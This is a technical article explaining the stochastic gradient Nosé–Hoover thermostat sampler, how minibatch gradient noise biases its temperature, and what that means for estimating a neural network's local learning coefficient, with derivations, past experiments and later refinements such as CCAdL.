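# The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat and its use in estimating the local learning coefficient

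## The local learning coefficient and why estimating it needs a sampler

The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) is an algorithm that draws random samples from a probability distribution over a statistical model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Nan Ding and colleagues published it in 2014 for Bayesian inference on datasets too large to read in full at every step. The research organisation Timaeus has since offered it in its software library devinterp as one way to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ). The LLC measures how degenerate a network's loss is around its trained parameters, or roughly how many ways the parameters can change while the loss stays almost the same. Researchers track the LLC over training because changes in it have coincided with qualitative changes in what a model does. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland,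 2025) cites several such studies, on language models of up to 100 million parameters.

The LLC can be computed exactly only for a few special families of models. Practical estimates average the loss over random samples, so their accuracy is limited by how well the sampler works.

### Volume near a minimum

A network with d parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space, and its average loss L(w) is a height above that point. Suppose training has ended at a minimum w₀. Collect all the nearby points whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than a small tolerance δ, and write Vol(δ) for the volume they fill. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent in the law that this volume obeys as δ goes to zero:

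Vol(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ

Here c is a constant. In some cases a power of log(1/δ) multiplies the right-hand side, but it changes so slowly that λ still determines how fast the volume shrinks. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error must be halved.

Near a non-degenerate minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has d positive eigenvalues κ₁, …, κ_d, and the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose half-width along the i-th eigenvector is √(2δ/κᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of these d half-widths, and therefore to δ^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The eigenvalues affect only the constant c, so every non-degenerate minimum of a given model has the same LLC, half the parameter count.

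For a single parameter with loss w⁴, the second derivative at zero vanishes, so the minimum is degenerate. The loss is below δ when |w| is below δ^(1/4), so the interval has length 2δ^(1/4) and λ = 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a quadratic. If the tolerance δ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the interval shrinks by a factor of 100 for w² but only 10 for w⁴. The same argument gives λ = 1/(2k) for a loss of w^(2k). Lau and colleagues illustrate a two-parameter case, w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is also 1/4, whereas a quadratic bowl in two dimensions has an LLC of 1.

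A formula based on the Hessian fails at such points because it divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is zero there. The exact method uses algebraic geometry. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) applies a theorem of Hironaka's to change coordinates near a minimum until the excess loss becomes a product of even powers, from which one can read off λ. Finding those coordinates is infeasible for a realistic nonlinear network. Measuring the volume directly is no easier in high dimension, as the LessWrong guide *learning coefficient estimation the details* explains. One can instead set up a distribution in which some average depends on λ, estimate that average by sampling, and solve for λ.

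### The estimator

Suppose points near w₀ occur with probability proportional to exp(−s(L(w) − L(w₀))), for some large number s. Points whose excess loss L(w) − L(w₀) is far above 1/s carry almost no weight, so the total weight Z(s), which is the normalising constant, is roughly proportional to Vol(1/s), and therefore to s^(−λ). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of log Z(s) with respect to s, which is roughly λ/s, so multiplying it by s gives roughly λ.

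The estimator of Lau and colleagues is this calculation with s = nβ:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) ), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the size of the dataset, and Lₙ is the average loss over it. L is the average loss over unlimited data, so it can't be computed. Lₙ(w₀) is the loss at the trained parameters, and E[Lₙ(w)] is the average loss over the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to a prior times exp(−nβLₙ(w)). Setting the inverse temperature β to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and a smaller β flattens it. For n = 100,000, the multiplier nβ is about 8,700, so an average loss 0.001 higher than the loss at the trained parameters corresponds to an LLC of about 8.7.

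The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who wanted to estimate the Bayes free energy, a standard score for comparing statistical models. For large n the free energy is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. Watanabe proved that the average of nLₙ(w) over the tempered posterior has the same two leading terms when β = 1/log n, so subtracting nLₙ(w₀) and dividing by log n leaves λ. At β = 1 the samples sit so close to the minimum that the random gap between Lₙ and L is as large as the signal. At β = 1/log n the posterior is flatter, and the signal grows like λ log n while the random part grows only like √(λ log n). Convergence is still slow, and the expansion that Lau and colleagues give implies a leftover fluctuation in λ̂ of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 2 for λ = 100 and a million data points.

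Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region of parameters, and for a local coefficient that region should be a small neighbourhood of w₀. Fencing a sampler in is awkward, so Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centred on w₀ and sample from the density proportional to

exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² )

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the prior pulls samples toward the trained parameters w₀. If γ is too small, the chain can move into a region of lower loss than w₀ and return a negative estimate. If it is too large, the pull outweighs the effect of the loss. For example, a quadratic direction with curvature κ should contribute 1/2 to the estimate, but with this prior it contributes ½ · nβκ/(nβκ + γ), which is close to 1/2 only when nβκ is much larger than γ. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the coefficient with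 this prior equals the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same prior, acknowledge that it departs from Watanabe's assumptions.

### Sampling with minibatches

What remains is to draw samples from that density. Classical methods compute the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset at every step, and many then accept or reject the step with a further calculation over the whole dataset. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, dropped both requirements. Their algorithm, SGLD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, skips the accept-or-reject step, and adds Gaussian noise. Applied to the LLC, one step is

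w ← w − (ε/2) · [ nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w₀) ] + η

where Lₘ is the average loss on a minibatch of m examples, ε is the step size, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in each coordinate. If U denotes the negative logarithm of the target density, the bracket is an estimate of its gradient ∇U. The gradient term pulls the chain downhill and the noise pushes it out again. With the exact gradient and a very small step the two balance, so that the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability.

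Researchers still regularly use SGLD to estimate the LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defines its LLC estimator through SGLD, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists chains of 400 to 2,000 steps, step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, and γ of 1 or 5. Lau and colleagues used far smaller steps on deep linear networks (stacks of matrix multiplications whose learning coefficient is known from a formula), from 5 × 10⁻⁷ down to 2 × 10⁻⁸ as the networks grew. They ran those chains for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and averaged over only the last tenth, since a chain that starts at w₀ needs time to climb to its typical loss. They regard the step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain is still climbing when the averaging begins, which biases λ̂ downwards,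 and if it is too large, the chain becomes unstable and gives estimates that are too high or not numbers.

Minibatches introduce noise into both the loss values and the gradients. To save computation, Lau and colleagues replace Lₙ(w) with the minibatch losses already computed for the gradient step. These losses are noisy but unbiased, and the noise mostly cancels in a long average. Gradient noise, however, changes the path the chain takes. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, separates the two sources of error and builds a correction for the loss noise, but states that it does not address the gradient noise.

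### Why the chain runs hot

Welling and Teh write the minibatch gradient as the true gradient plus a random error with mean zero and variance V. The update multiplies the gradient by ε/2, so this error adds (ε/2)²V to the variance of each step, on top of the ε that the algorithm injects on purpose. The total is

ε + ε²V/4 = ε · (1 + εV/4)

If a chain has the same gradient term but noise of variance εT, then for small steps its stationary density is approximately proportional to exp(−U/T) instead of exp(−U). In physics terms, it samples at temperature T, while the target temperature is 1. Gradient noise therefore raises the effective temperature to about T = 1 + εV/4.

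Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, worked out one case without approximation. For a single parameter with a Gaussian posterior, minibatch noise multiplies the long-run variance of the chain by exactly 1 + εV/4, compared with a chain that uses full gradients at the same step size. (The full-gradient chain is already slightly too wide, because its steps are finite.)

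The size of the excess depends on the data. The gradient in SGLD is multiplied by nβ, so V is roughly (nβ)²σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the loss gradient across examples. With the settings Lau and colleagues used for their smallest networks (n = 100,000, m = 500 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷), the excess temperature is about 0.019σ². The chain is then 2 per cent too hot if σ² = 1 and 19 per cent too hot if σ² = 10. With σ² = 1 and batches of 32, it is 29 per cent too hot. In a real network, σ² differs between directions and changes as the chain moves, so no single value of T applies throughout.

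Welling and Teh's remedy was to shrink ε towards zero during the run. The injected noise variance falls like ε and the gradient noise variance like ε², so the gradient noise eventually becomes negligible. But the chain explores more slowly as the steps shrink, and LLC estimates in practice use a fixed step. With a fixed step small enough to make the gradient noise negligible, Welling and Teh estimate that crossing the posterior takes on the order of n/m steps, a full pass through the data. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, acknowledge that using minibatch gradients removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

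One could instead inject less noise to compensate for the noise the minibatches add. Vollmer and colleagues derive such a correction, which cancels the effect of minibatch noise to first order in ε. It requires the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which has 10¹² entries for a model with a million parameters. The correction can also make sampling worse. In their toy problem with 1,000 data points, the corrected algorithm beat plain SGLD at every step size they tried with batches of 200 points, but did worse at large step sizes with batches of 10.

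### From temperature to the estimate

A one-parameter example shows what a wrong temperature does to the LLC. Let the excess loss be a·w^(2k) for some constant a > 0, so that the true coefficient is 1/(2k), and leave out the spring γ. A chain at effective temperature T samples from the density proportional to exp(−b·w^(2k)), where b = nβa/T. Integrating that function by parts over the whole line gives

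∫ exp(−b·w^(2k)) dw = 2kb · ∫ w^(2k) exp(−b·w^(2k)) dw

Dividing both sides by the left-hand integral turns the right-hand side into an average over the chain: 1 = 2kb · E[w^(2k)]. Hence E[w^(2k)] = 1/(2kb) = T/(2k·nβ·a). The estimator multiplies the average excess loss, a·E[w^(2k)], by nβ, and so

λ̂ = T/(2k)

The true value is 1/(2k). The constant a cancels, and the relative error is T − 1 for every k. For the loss w⁴, a chain whose temperature is 10 per cent too high gives 0.275 instead of 0.25. More data does not reduce this error if T stays the same.

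For k = 1 this is the equipartition theorem of physics, by which each quadratic direction has an average energy of half the temperature. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) extends the analogy to degenerate models, with the learning coefficient corresponding to a heat capacity. An LLC estimate is then a measured energy divided by a temperature assumed to be 1.

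If the loss is a sum of such terms, each in its own parameter, the estimate is the sum of Tᵢ/(2kᵢ), and the noisiest directions distort it most. When a network's true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues suggest interpreting estimates by comparison, which a temperature error common to all measurements would do little to harm. But gradient noise changes as a network trains, and a change in T between two checkpoints cannot be distinguished from a change in λ. Estimating λ from the variance of the loss along the chain, as Cai does, removes the need for Lₙ(w₀) but does not solve this problem. In the example above, that variance scales with T², so the temperature error would enter twice.

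This derivation assumes one fixed temperature, no spring term, and a chain that has reached its stationary distribution. The last assumption can fail for degenerate losses. When k is 2 or more, the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that implies even full-gradient SGLD then diverges. They know of no convergence guarantee for SGLD that covers deep linear networks, and they call its success near a minimum an open theoretical problem.

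Still, the effect is clearly large enough to make temperature worth controlling. SGLD doesn't measure its own temperature, and the quantity that sets it, V, takes a lot of computation to measure and keeps changing. Can a sampler hold the right temperature without measuring the gradient noise?

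## How the 2014 thermostat algorithm works

SGNHT gives every parameter a momentum and uses the momenta to measure the chain's temperature. This is easy because the correct distribution of the momenta is known before sampling starts. Temperature is hard to measure from the parameters themselves, because how far they should spread isn't known in advance. The use of momentum came from an algorithm published earlier in 2014, which still needed an estimate of the gradient noise.

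### Momentum, friction and an unknown noise

Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, built their sampler, SGHMC, on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an older method that uses the full dataset. They explain the older method with a stock analogy of a hockey puck sliding over frictionless ice of varying height. The puck's position is w, and the height of the ice there is U(w), the negative log-posterior. The puck has a momentum p, with one component per parameter, so it coasts along valleys where SGLD would take a random walk. The target is the joint density exp(−U(w) − ½p·p), with every mass set to 1. Discarding the momenta leaves values of w that follow exp(−U(w)), the posterior.

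If minibatch gradients replace the exact ones, their noise acts like a random wind that keeps adding energy. Chen and colleagues prove that the chain's distribution then spreads out over time, and in their simulation of a quadratic bowl the puck drifted far from its noise-free path. Their remedy, which turns the method into SGHMC, is friction, as if the game had moved from ice to asphalt. With time step h and friction A, one step is

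p ← p − h∇Ũ(w) − hAp + N(0, 2(A − B̂)h)

w ← w + hp

Here ∇Ũ is the minibatch estimate of ∇U, and N(0, v) is fresh Gaussian noise with variance v in each coordinate. If the minibatch error has variance V, it adds h²V to the variance of each momentum update. Setting B = hV/2 makes this equal to 2Bh, so B measures the strength of the gradient noise on the same scale as A. B̂ is the user's estimate of B, and the algorithm reduces the noise it injects by that amount.

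Friction and noise balance at the temperature

T = 1 + (B − B̂)/A

A perfect estimate gives T = 1. With B̂ = 0, the simplest choice, the chain's temperature is too high by B/A. Momentum alone does not reduce this error. An SGLD chain that drifts downhill at the same average speed has step size ε = 2h/A, and its excess temperature, derived above as εV/4, also equals B/A. Raising A lowers the temperature error, but with enough friction SGHMC becomes SGLD and loses the benefit of momentum.

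Estimating B takes a lot of computation. According to Chen and colleagues, a full noise matrix requires computation of order d²m per step for a batch of m examples, plus d³ to generate matching noise, and they use a diagonal matrix for large models. Even a good estimate of V may not be enough, because the supplementary material to the SGNHT paper reports that B also depends on how one discretises the dynamics, and that it grew faster than h in practice.

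### A thermostat from molecular simulation

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats*, noticed a condition that SGHMC does not enforce. In the target density each momentum is a standard normal variable, so

E[p·p]/d = 1

The thermal equilibrium condition in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats* requires the kinetic temperature, p·p/d, to average 1. This is equivalent to an average kinetic energy of ½ per parameter. Computing the kinetic temperature takes no data, because the momenta are already in memory. If it averages 1.2, the chain is about 20 per cent too hot and needs more friction.

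Physicists who simulate molecules had faced the same control problem decades earlier. In 1984, Shuichi Nosé proposed a way to hold a simulated system at a fixed temperature, and William Hoover simplified it in *Canonical dynamics* (1985). In Hoover's version, the friction is a variable that rises while the kinetic energy is too high and falls while it is too low. The equations contain no randomness, so a simulation can fail to explore the whole distribution. *Singly-Thermostated Ergodicity in Gibbs' Canonical Ensemble and the 2016 Ian Snook Prize* (2016) reports that, for a single particle in a quadratic well with all constants set to 1, the region of chaotic motion holds only six per cent of the target distribution.

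Before Ding and colleagues, Jones and Leimkuhler had used such a thermostat against noise of unknown strength in a paper on molecular dynamics, which Leimkuhler and Shang (2015) credit in *Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems*. Shang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Covariance-Controlled Adaptive Langevin Thermostat for Large-Scale Bayesian Sampling*, call SGNHT "essentially equivalent" to that earlier method. Ding and colleagues added the application to Bayesian inference with minibatches.

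### The algorithm line by line

In continuous time, SGNHT consists of three equations:

dw = p dt

dp = −∇Ũ(w) dt − ξp dt + √(2A) dW

dξ = (p·p/d − 1) dt

The term dW is Gaussian noise with variance dt in each coordinate. The fixed friction of SGHMC has become the thermostat variable ξ, and A, the diffusion factor, now sets only the strength of the deliberate noise. The user chooses h and A. Algorithm 1 in the paper starts with p drawn from a standard normal distribution and ξ = A, and then repeats four operations:

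1. Compute ∇Ũ(w) on a new minibatch. For the LLC, this is nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w₀), the same bracket as in the SGLD step.
2. Update the momentum: p ← p − ξph − ∇Ũ(w)h + N(0, 2Ah). Friction shrinks it, the gradient pushes it downhill, and the noise shakes it.
3. Move the parameters: w ← w + ph.
4. Update the friction: ξ ← ξ + (p·p/d − 1)h. If the kinetic temperature is above 1, the next step has more friction, and if it is below 1, less.

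B and B̂ do not appear in these updates. Each step computes one minibatch gradient, as in SGLD, and stores one extra vector the size of w and one extra number. There is no accept-or-reject step. Normal Computing's *SGNHT*, a current software implementation, uses essentially the same updates. Its default friction is 0.01, and it accepts an optional noise estimate, which defaults to zero.

### Where the friction settles

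Suppose the gradient noise has the same constant strength B in every direction. In each unit of time, the two sources of noise together add A + B of energy per parameter, and friction removes ξ·(p·p/d). The true gradient only converts potential energy into kinetic energy and back. In a steady state, the energy added must equal the energy removed, and ξ must have stopped drifting, which happens only when p·p/d averages 1. Both conditions hold only if ξ averages A + B. This is the friction that SGHMC would have needed, and a user can estimate B afterwards by averaging ξ and subtracting A.

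Correct kinetic energy does not by itself guarantee that w has the right distribution. For that, Ding and colleagues prove a general theorem about samplers of this kind. A density is stationary if, at every point, the flow of probability in equals the flow out, a balance that physicists write as the Fokker–Planck equation. The theorem requires a joint density that satisfies this balance and that reduces to exp(−U(w)) once one integrates out the extra variables. For SGNHT the density is

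ρ(w, p, ξ) ∝ exp( −U(w) − ½p·p − (d/2)(ξ − A − B)² )

When we substitute ρ into the balance equation, the terms containing ∇U cancel, as they do in frictionless motion. Each remaining term is a multiple of (p·p − d)ρ. The coefficients are −ξ from friction, A + B from the noise, and ξ − (A + B) from the thermostat. These sum to zero, so ρ is stationary. Integrating over p and ξ leaves a density proportional to exp(−U(w)). The unknown B only shifts the centre of the distribution of ξ, and the user discards ξ.

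The variance of ξ under this density is 1/d, so for a network with a million parameters ξ varies by only about 0.001 around its mean. Ding and colleagues also derive a version for noise that differs between directions, which replaces ξ with a d × d matrix of frictions, but it takes too much computation to run. They use the single number because it worked well in their experiments. They defend the assumption of constant noise by arguing that the posterior is narrow when there is a lot of data, though later authors dispute this.

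The proof also treats the gradient noise as continuous and ignores the other errors caused by a finite step size. Ding and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and defer a more rigorous treatment. Leimkuhler and Shang find that the bias of this particular update scheme generally shrinks only in proportion to the step size h.

The added noise, A, helps the chain reach its stationary distribution. The chain already has too much noise from the stochastic gradients, but the strength of that noise, B, is proportional to the step size h, as Leimkuhler and Shang point out. With small steps and A = 0, little randomness would remain, and the dynamics would approach the deterministic thermostat, which leaves regions unexplored. Leimkuhler, Sachs and Stoltz prove in *Hypocoercivity Properties of Adaptive Langevin Dynamics* that, with noise present, the continuous-time dynamics converge exponentially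 fast to the stationary distribution, at a rate that depends on the method's parameters.

### The rescaled form and the speed of the thermostat

For their machine learning experiments, Ding and colleagues changed variables, following a similar step by Chen and colleagues. They set u = ph, η = h², α = ξh and a = Ah. Multiplying the momentum and friction updates by h gives

u ← u − αu − η∇Ũ(w) + N(0, 2aη)

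w ← w + u

α ← α + (u·u/d − η)

The first two lines are now stochastic gradient descent with momentum, plus noise. The learning rate is η and the momentum coefficient is 1 − α, so a user can reuse settings from ordinary training.

The third line determines how fast the thermostat works. Since u·u = η(p·p), the change in α per step is

Δα = η · (p·p/d − 1)

or η times the excess of the kinetic temperature over its target. Suppose the chain is at twice the right temperature, an excess of 1, and needs α to rise by 0.01. At η = 10⁻⁷ this takes 100,000 steps, and at η = 10⁻⁴ it takes 100. These figures are optimistic, because the excess shrinks as the friction grows. Once α is near its final value α* = a + ηV/2, the remaining gap falls by about two-thirds every α*/η steps, provided that the momenta adjust much faster than α does.

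With a small η, the thermostat can adjust too slowly to have much effect. Over 2,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁷, an excess of 1 would raise α by only 0.0002. If α started at 0.01, the friction would stay almost constant, much like SGHMC with B̂ = 0. A smaller η also reduces the gradient noise that needs correcting, which contributes ηV/2 to α*. But V grows with (nβ)², so for a large dataset the noise can be substantial even at a small η.

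### The experiments of 2014

Ding and colleagues began with a one-dimensional surface with two valleys, U(w) = (w + 4)(w + 1)(w − 1)(w − 3)/14 + 0.5. They added gradient noise of known strength B = 1, set h = 0.01 and A = 0, and drew a million samples in each run. With friction fixed at 1, which matches the noise, the samples followed the true density. The balance of friction and noise predicts a temperature of 1 for this run. With friction fixed at 10, the predicted temperature is 0.1, and the kinetic energy collapsed and the chain got stuck in one valley. With friction fixed at 0.1, the predicted temperature is 10, and the chain resembled a random walk. When the thermostat controlled the friction ξ instead, ξ settled at 1 and the samples were about as accurate as with friction fixed at 1.

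The next test used noise from real minibatches. The task was to infer the mean of a normal distribution with known variance 1 from 100 data points, using batches of 10. The minibatch gradient then has a variance of roughly 100²/10 = 1,000, whatever the current value of the mean, so B is about 5 at h = 0.01 and 0.5 at h = 0.001. For A = 1, ξ should therefore settle near 6 at the larger step and near 1.5 at the smaller one. This fits the results of Ding and colleagues, in which ξ stayed close to A at h = 0.001 and rose far above it at h = 0.01. SGNHT sampled accurately at all four combinations of h and A. SGHMC was accurate only with the small step and the large A, the only combination with B/A as low as 0.05.

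In a harder version, the variance was also unknown, so the noise strength depended on the chain's position and the theorem no longer applied. The table gives the error of the estimated density and the autocorrelation time, which is roughly the number of steps needed for one independent sample.

| h | A | SGHMC error | SGNHT error | SGHMC autocorrelation time | SGNHT autocorrelation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
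| 0.01 | 1 | 0.629 | 0.175 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.286 | 0.026 | 38 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.091 | 68 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.136 | 0.053 | 357 | 425 |

SGHMC's errors in the two middle rows, which have the same ratio h/A, are nearly equal, as one would expect if temperature is the main problem. SGNHT had the lower error in every row, though usually with a longer autocorrelation time at the same settings. Its practical advantage is that it can use faster settings. With h = 0.001 and A = 1, it was more accurate than SGHMC at its best and needed about a fifteenth as many steps per independent sample. In a similar comparison by Shang and colleagues, SGNHT had the lower error in three of the four settings, and SGHMC had a slightly lower error with the small step and large A.

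The remaining experiments compared the two samplers on prediction. For MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the model was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, or about 80,000 parameters. Ding and colleagues used batches of only 20 images, to make the gradient noise large, and ran 50,000 steps with η between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁷. They also predicted film ratings by matrix factorisation, on the Movielens dataset (about 1 million ratings) and the Netflix dataset (about 100 million), and fitted a topic model with 30 topics to 765 abstracts from a machine learning conference. Validation data determined the settings for each sampler. Lower scores are better throughout:

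| Task | Measure | SGHMC | SGNHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | test error, % | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| Movielens | root mean square error | 0.8582 | 0.8572 |
| Netflix | root mean square error | 0.8232 | 0.8224 |
| Topic model | perplexity | 1125.2 | 1102.7 |

With well-chosen settings, the differences between SGNHT and SGHMC were small. On MNIST the gap was 10 images out of 10,000. The thermostat made more difference at large step sizes, where SGHMC got steadily worse and diverged with the smaller a and the largest η. On both film datasets, the best η for SGNHT was four times the best η for SGHMC.

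An LLC estimate needs the average training loss over the chain to be accurate to within a small fraction of its excess over the loss at w₀, and none of this tests that. A sampler can predict well at a somewhat wrong temperature, because its predictions are averaged over many samples and judged only on their final accuracy. Ding and colleagues also report that SGNHT's kinetic energy stayed around its target of 0.5, while SGHMC's was usually higher. That confirms that the controller works, but the average over all the momenta can be correct while individual directions run too hot or too cold.

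## When the thermostat samples correctly: objections and repairs, 2014 to 2025

Referees spotted this weakness before the paper by Ding and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The published reviews contain two technical objections.

One anonymous reviewer pointed out that the error in a minibatch gradient generally depends on where the chain is. In that case, there is no guarantee that the dynamics have a stationary distribution, or even that they don't diverge. The reviewer called the methodology "flawed" and preferred Firefly Monte Carlo, which also works on subsets of the data but samples exactly. The meta-reviewer was more concerned that a single friction cannot correct noise that differs between directions. The meta-reviewer wrote, "The sampler won't be correct," but judged the experiments good enough to accept the paper.

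Ding and colleagues replied that the first objection was about discretisation error, because the noise strength B vanishes with the step size h and leaves the continuous equations intact. They also named a class of models for which the gradient variance V is constant, those with a log-likelihood of the form w·φ(x) − G(w). In these models the data enter the gradient only through φ(x), whose spread across examples does not depend on w. For other models they had checked only that a leading correction to the stationary density exists. They added that SGNHT ran over 2,000 times faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full data, whereas the speed-up in Firefly's own experiments was less than 30 times.

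The reply doesn't address unequal noise. Its firmest part also doesn't apply to LLC estimation, because a neural network's log-likelihood doesn't have the special form as a function of the weights.

### One friction, many noise levels

The meta-reviewer's objection can be worked out with numbers. The calculation below is a derivation under constant noise, with small steps and directions that do not interact. Let B_i be the noise strength in direction i. With thousands of parameters ξ barely fluctuates, so each direction behaves as if its friction were fixed at ξ, and its temperature is (A + B_i)/ξ. Sekkat and Stoltz (2021), in *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics*, obtain the corresponding formula for a fixed friction and equal noise. The thermostat makes the temperatures average 1, which forces ξ to A + B̄, where B̄ is the mean of the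 B_i. Hence

T_i = (A + B_i)/(A + B̄)

Take 1,000 directions with loss w² and B = 3, another 1,000 with loss w⁴ and B = 0, and set A = 1. The mean noise is 1.5 and ξ settles at 2.5. The w² directions run at temperature 4/2.5 = 1.6 and the w⁴ directions at 1/2.5 = 0.4. The true LLC is 1,000/2 + 1,000/4 = 750. Since each direction contributes in proportion to its temperature, the estimate is

λ̂ = 1.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 250 = 900

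which is 20 per cent too high, although the kinetic energy is exactly on target. SGHMC with the same A and no noise estimate would do far worse: its temperatures would be 4 and 1, and its estimate 2,250. If the noise were in the w⁴ directions instead, SGNHT would return 600. Raising A to 10 in the original example brings the estimate down to about 783, at the price of slower exploration.

If every direction is quadratic, each contributes T_i/2. The temperatures average 1, so the errors cancel and the total is d/2, however uneven the noise. A test on a non-degenerate model therefore can't reveal this fault in an LLC estimate. The fault appears only when the noise level and the degeneracy vary together.

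Gradient noise and curvature probably do vary together. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits its data, a standard result in statistics equates the covariance of the per-example gradients at the minimum with the Hessian. Gradient noise at the minimum is then strongest along sharply curved directions and zero along flat ones. This is the pattern in the first example, and on its own it would push SGNHT's estimates up. It is hard to say how far, because parameters in a real network interact and energy can flow from hot directions to cold ones.

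The full correction uses a matrix of frictions, which Ding and colleagues derived but did not run. Sekkat and Stoltz show that the correct posterior is stationary under this scheme for any constant noise covariance. They do not show that the chain converges to it. They call that question far from trivial, because noise in only d momenta must drive about d²/2 frictions. A model with a million parameters would need about half a trillion frictions. *High-Order Stochastic Gradient Thermostats for Bayesian Learning of Deep Models* (2015) compromises by using one friction per parameter. In the example above, this would restore all the temperatures to 1, but it can't correct for noise that is correlated between parameters.

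### Noise that changes with position

Even with a matrix of frictions, the thermostat assumes that the noise is the same wherever the chain goes. Shang and colleagues reject Ding and colleagues' argument that a narrow posterior makes this assumption safe, because the posterior's width does not determine whether the noise is constant, and in general it isn't. They also repeat the 2014 reviewer's doubt that a stationary distribution exists when the noise varies. The argument is even weaker for the LLC, since the estimator flattens the posterior by design and the posterior is widest along degenerate directions.

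Sekkat and Stoltz put a size on the damage. Write Σ(w) for the covariance of the gradient noise at w, apart from a factor that depends on the batch size. They bound the minibatch error by a multiple of

h × (batch factor) × (distance between Σ and the nearest covariance the friction can absorb)

where the distance is an average over the posterior. A fixed friction absorbs nothing, so the whole of Σ counts. With a matrix thermostat the nearest covariance is the posterior average of Σ, and only the variation around that average counts. This explains why the thermostat helps even where its assumption is false. In their example with a mixture of two Gaussians, the covariance changed substantially over the region the chain explored, and the thermostat reduced the bias without removing it. They propose letting the friction depend on the current parameters to reduce it further.

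The bound holds even for batches of a single example and does not require Gaussian noise. But it applies only if the discretised chain has a stationary distribution, so it doesn't settle the reviewer's objection.

### Better steps and a measured friction

Some of the error comes from the way the 2014 algorithm takes its steps, and that part can be reduced with little extra computation. Leimkuhler and Shang split the SGNHT equations into four pieces that can each be solved exactly: the gradient's push on the momentum, the movement of the parameters, the friction with its added noise, and the thermostat update. Their integrator applies half a step each of the push, the movement and the thermostat, then a full step of friction and noise, and then the same half-steps in reverse order. It reuses the last gradient at the start of the next step, so it still needs only one gradient per step.

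For a Bayesian logistic regression with three parameters, 1,000 data points and batches of 100, this scheme could use almost four times the step size of the original at the same accuracy, so it needed about a quarter as many steps. The original became unstable just above a step size of h = 0.02, while the new scheme at h = 0.1 was more accurate than SGLD at h = 0.01. The new scheme's error shrinks in proportion to h² with full gradients, but Leimkuhler and Shang expect it to shrink only in proportion to h in general when gradients are noisy. Its advantages in that case are a smaller error constant and better stability.

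They also make the thermostat's speed adjustable. In their version, a "thermal mass" μ divides the excess of p·p over its target, and the 2014 algorithm corresponds to μ = d. They used μ = 10 throughout, which in a simulation of 500 particles made the friction react about 150 times faster than under the 2014 rule. Values much smaller than 10 made the results worse. For LLC chains whose friction hardly moves in a few thousand steps, μ is an obvious setting to change.

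None of this touches unequal or varying noise. For that, Shang and colleagues designed the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat (CCAdL), which adds one more friction term to the momentum equation:

−(h/2) Σ(w) p

Here Σ(w) is the full covariance of the minibatch gradient. The term adds exactly the friction needed to balance the gradient noise in each direction at the current point. In the example with 2,000 directions, direction i would have total friction A + B_i and total noise A + B_i, and the estimate would be 750. The thermostat variable ξ then averages A and corrects only for errors in the estimate of Σ. If Σ is known, the posterior is stationary even when the noise varies.

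In practice one must estimate Σ from the spread of the individual gradients within each batch. Shang and colleagues call the full matrix infeasible in high dimension and use only its diagonal, one variance per parameter. CCAdL therefore requires the measurement that SGNHT was meant to avoid, though it tolerates a poor estimate better than SGHMC does. When inferring a normal distribution's mean and variance, CCAdL had a lower error than SGNHT at all four combinations of h and A, by about half in the best case (0.0021 against 0.0044). On larger classification problems, CCAdL worked with small values of A, whereas SGNHT needed a large one.

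CCAdL averages its covariance estimates over the whole run with equal weight, so the estimate drifts towards a constant instead of tracking Σ(w) as intended. Wei and Shang (2026), in *Improving the stability of the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat*, found that this average also seemed to make the method unstable at large step sizes. Their modified version, mCCAdL, estimates the covariance from the current batch alone and arranges the steps symmetrically. It also replaces CCAdL's crude friction step with a close approximation to the exact solution, which multiplies the momentum by the exponential of −h²Σ/2. This product can be computed without forming the matrix exponential.

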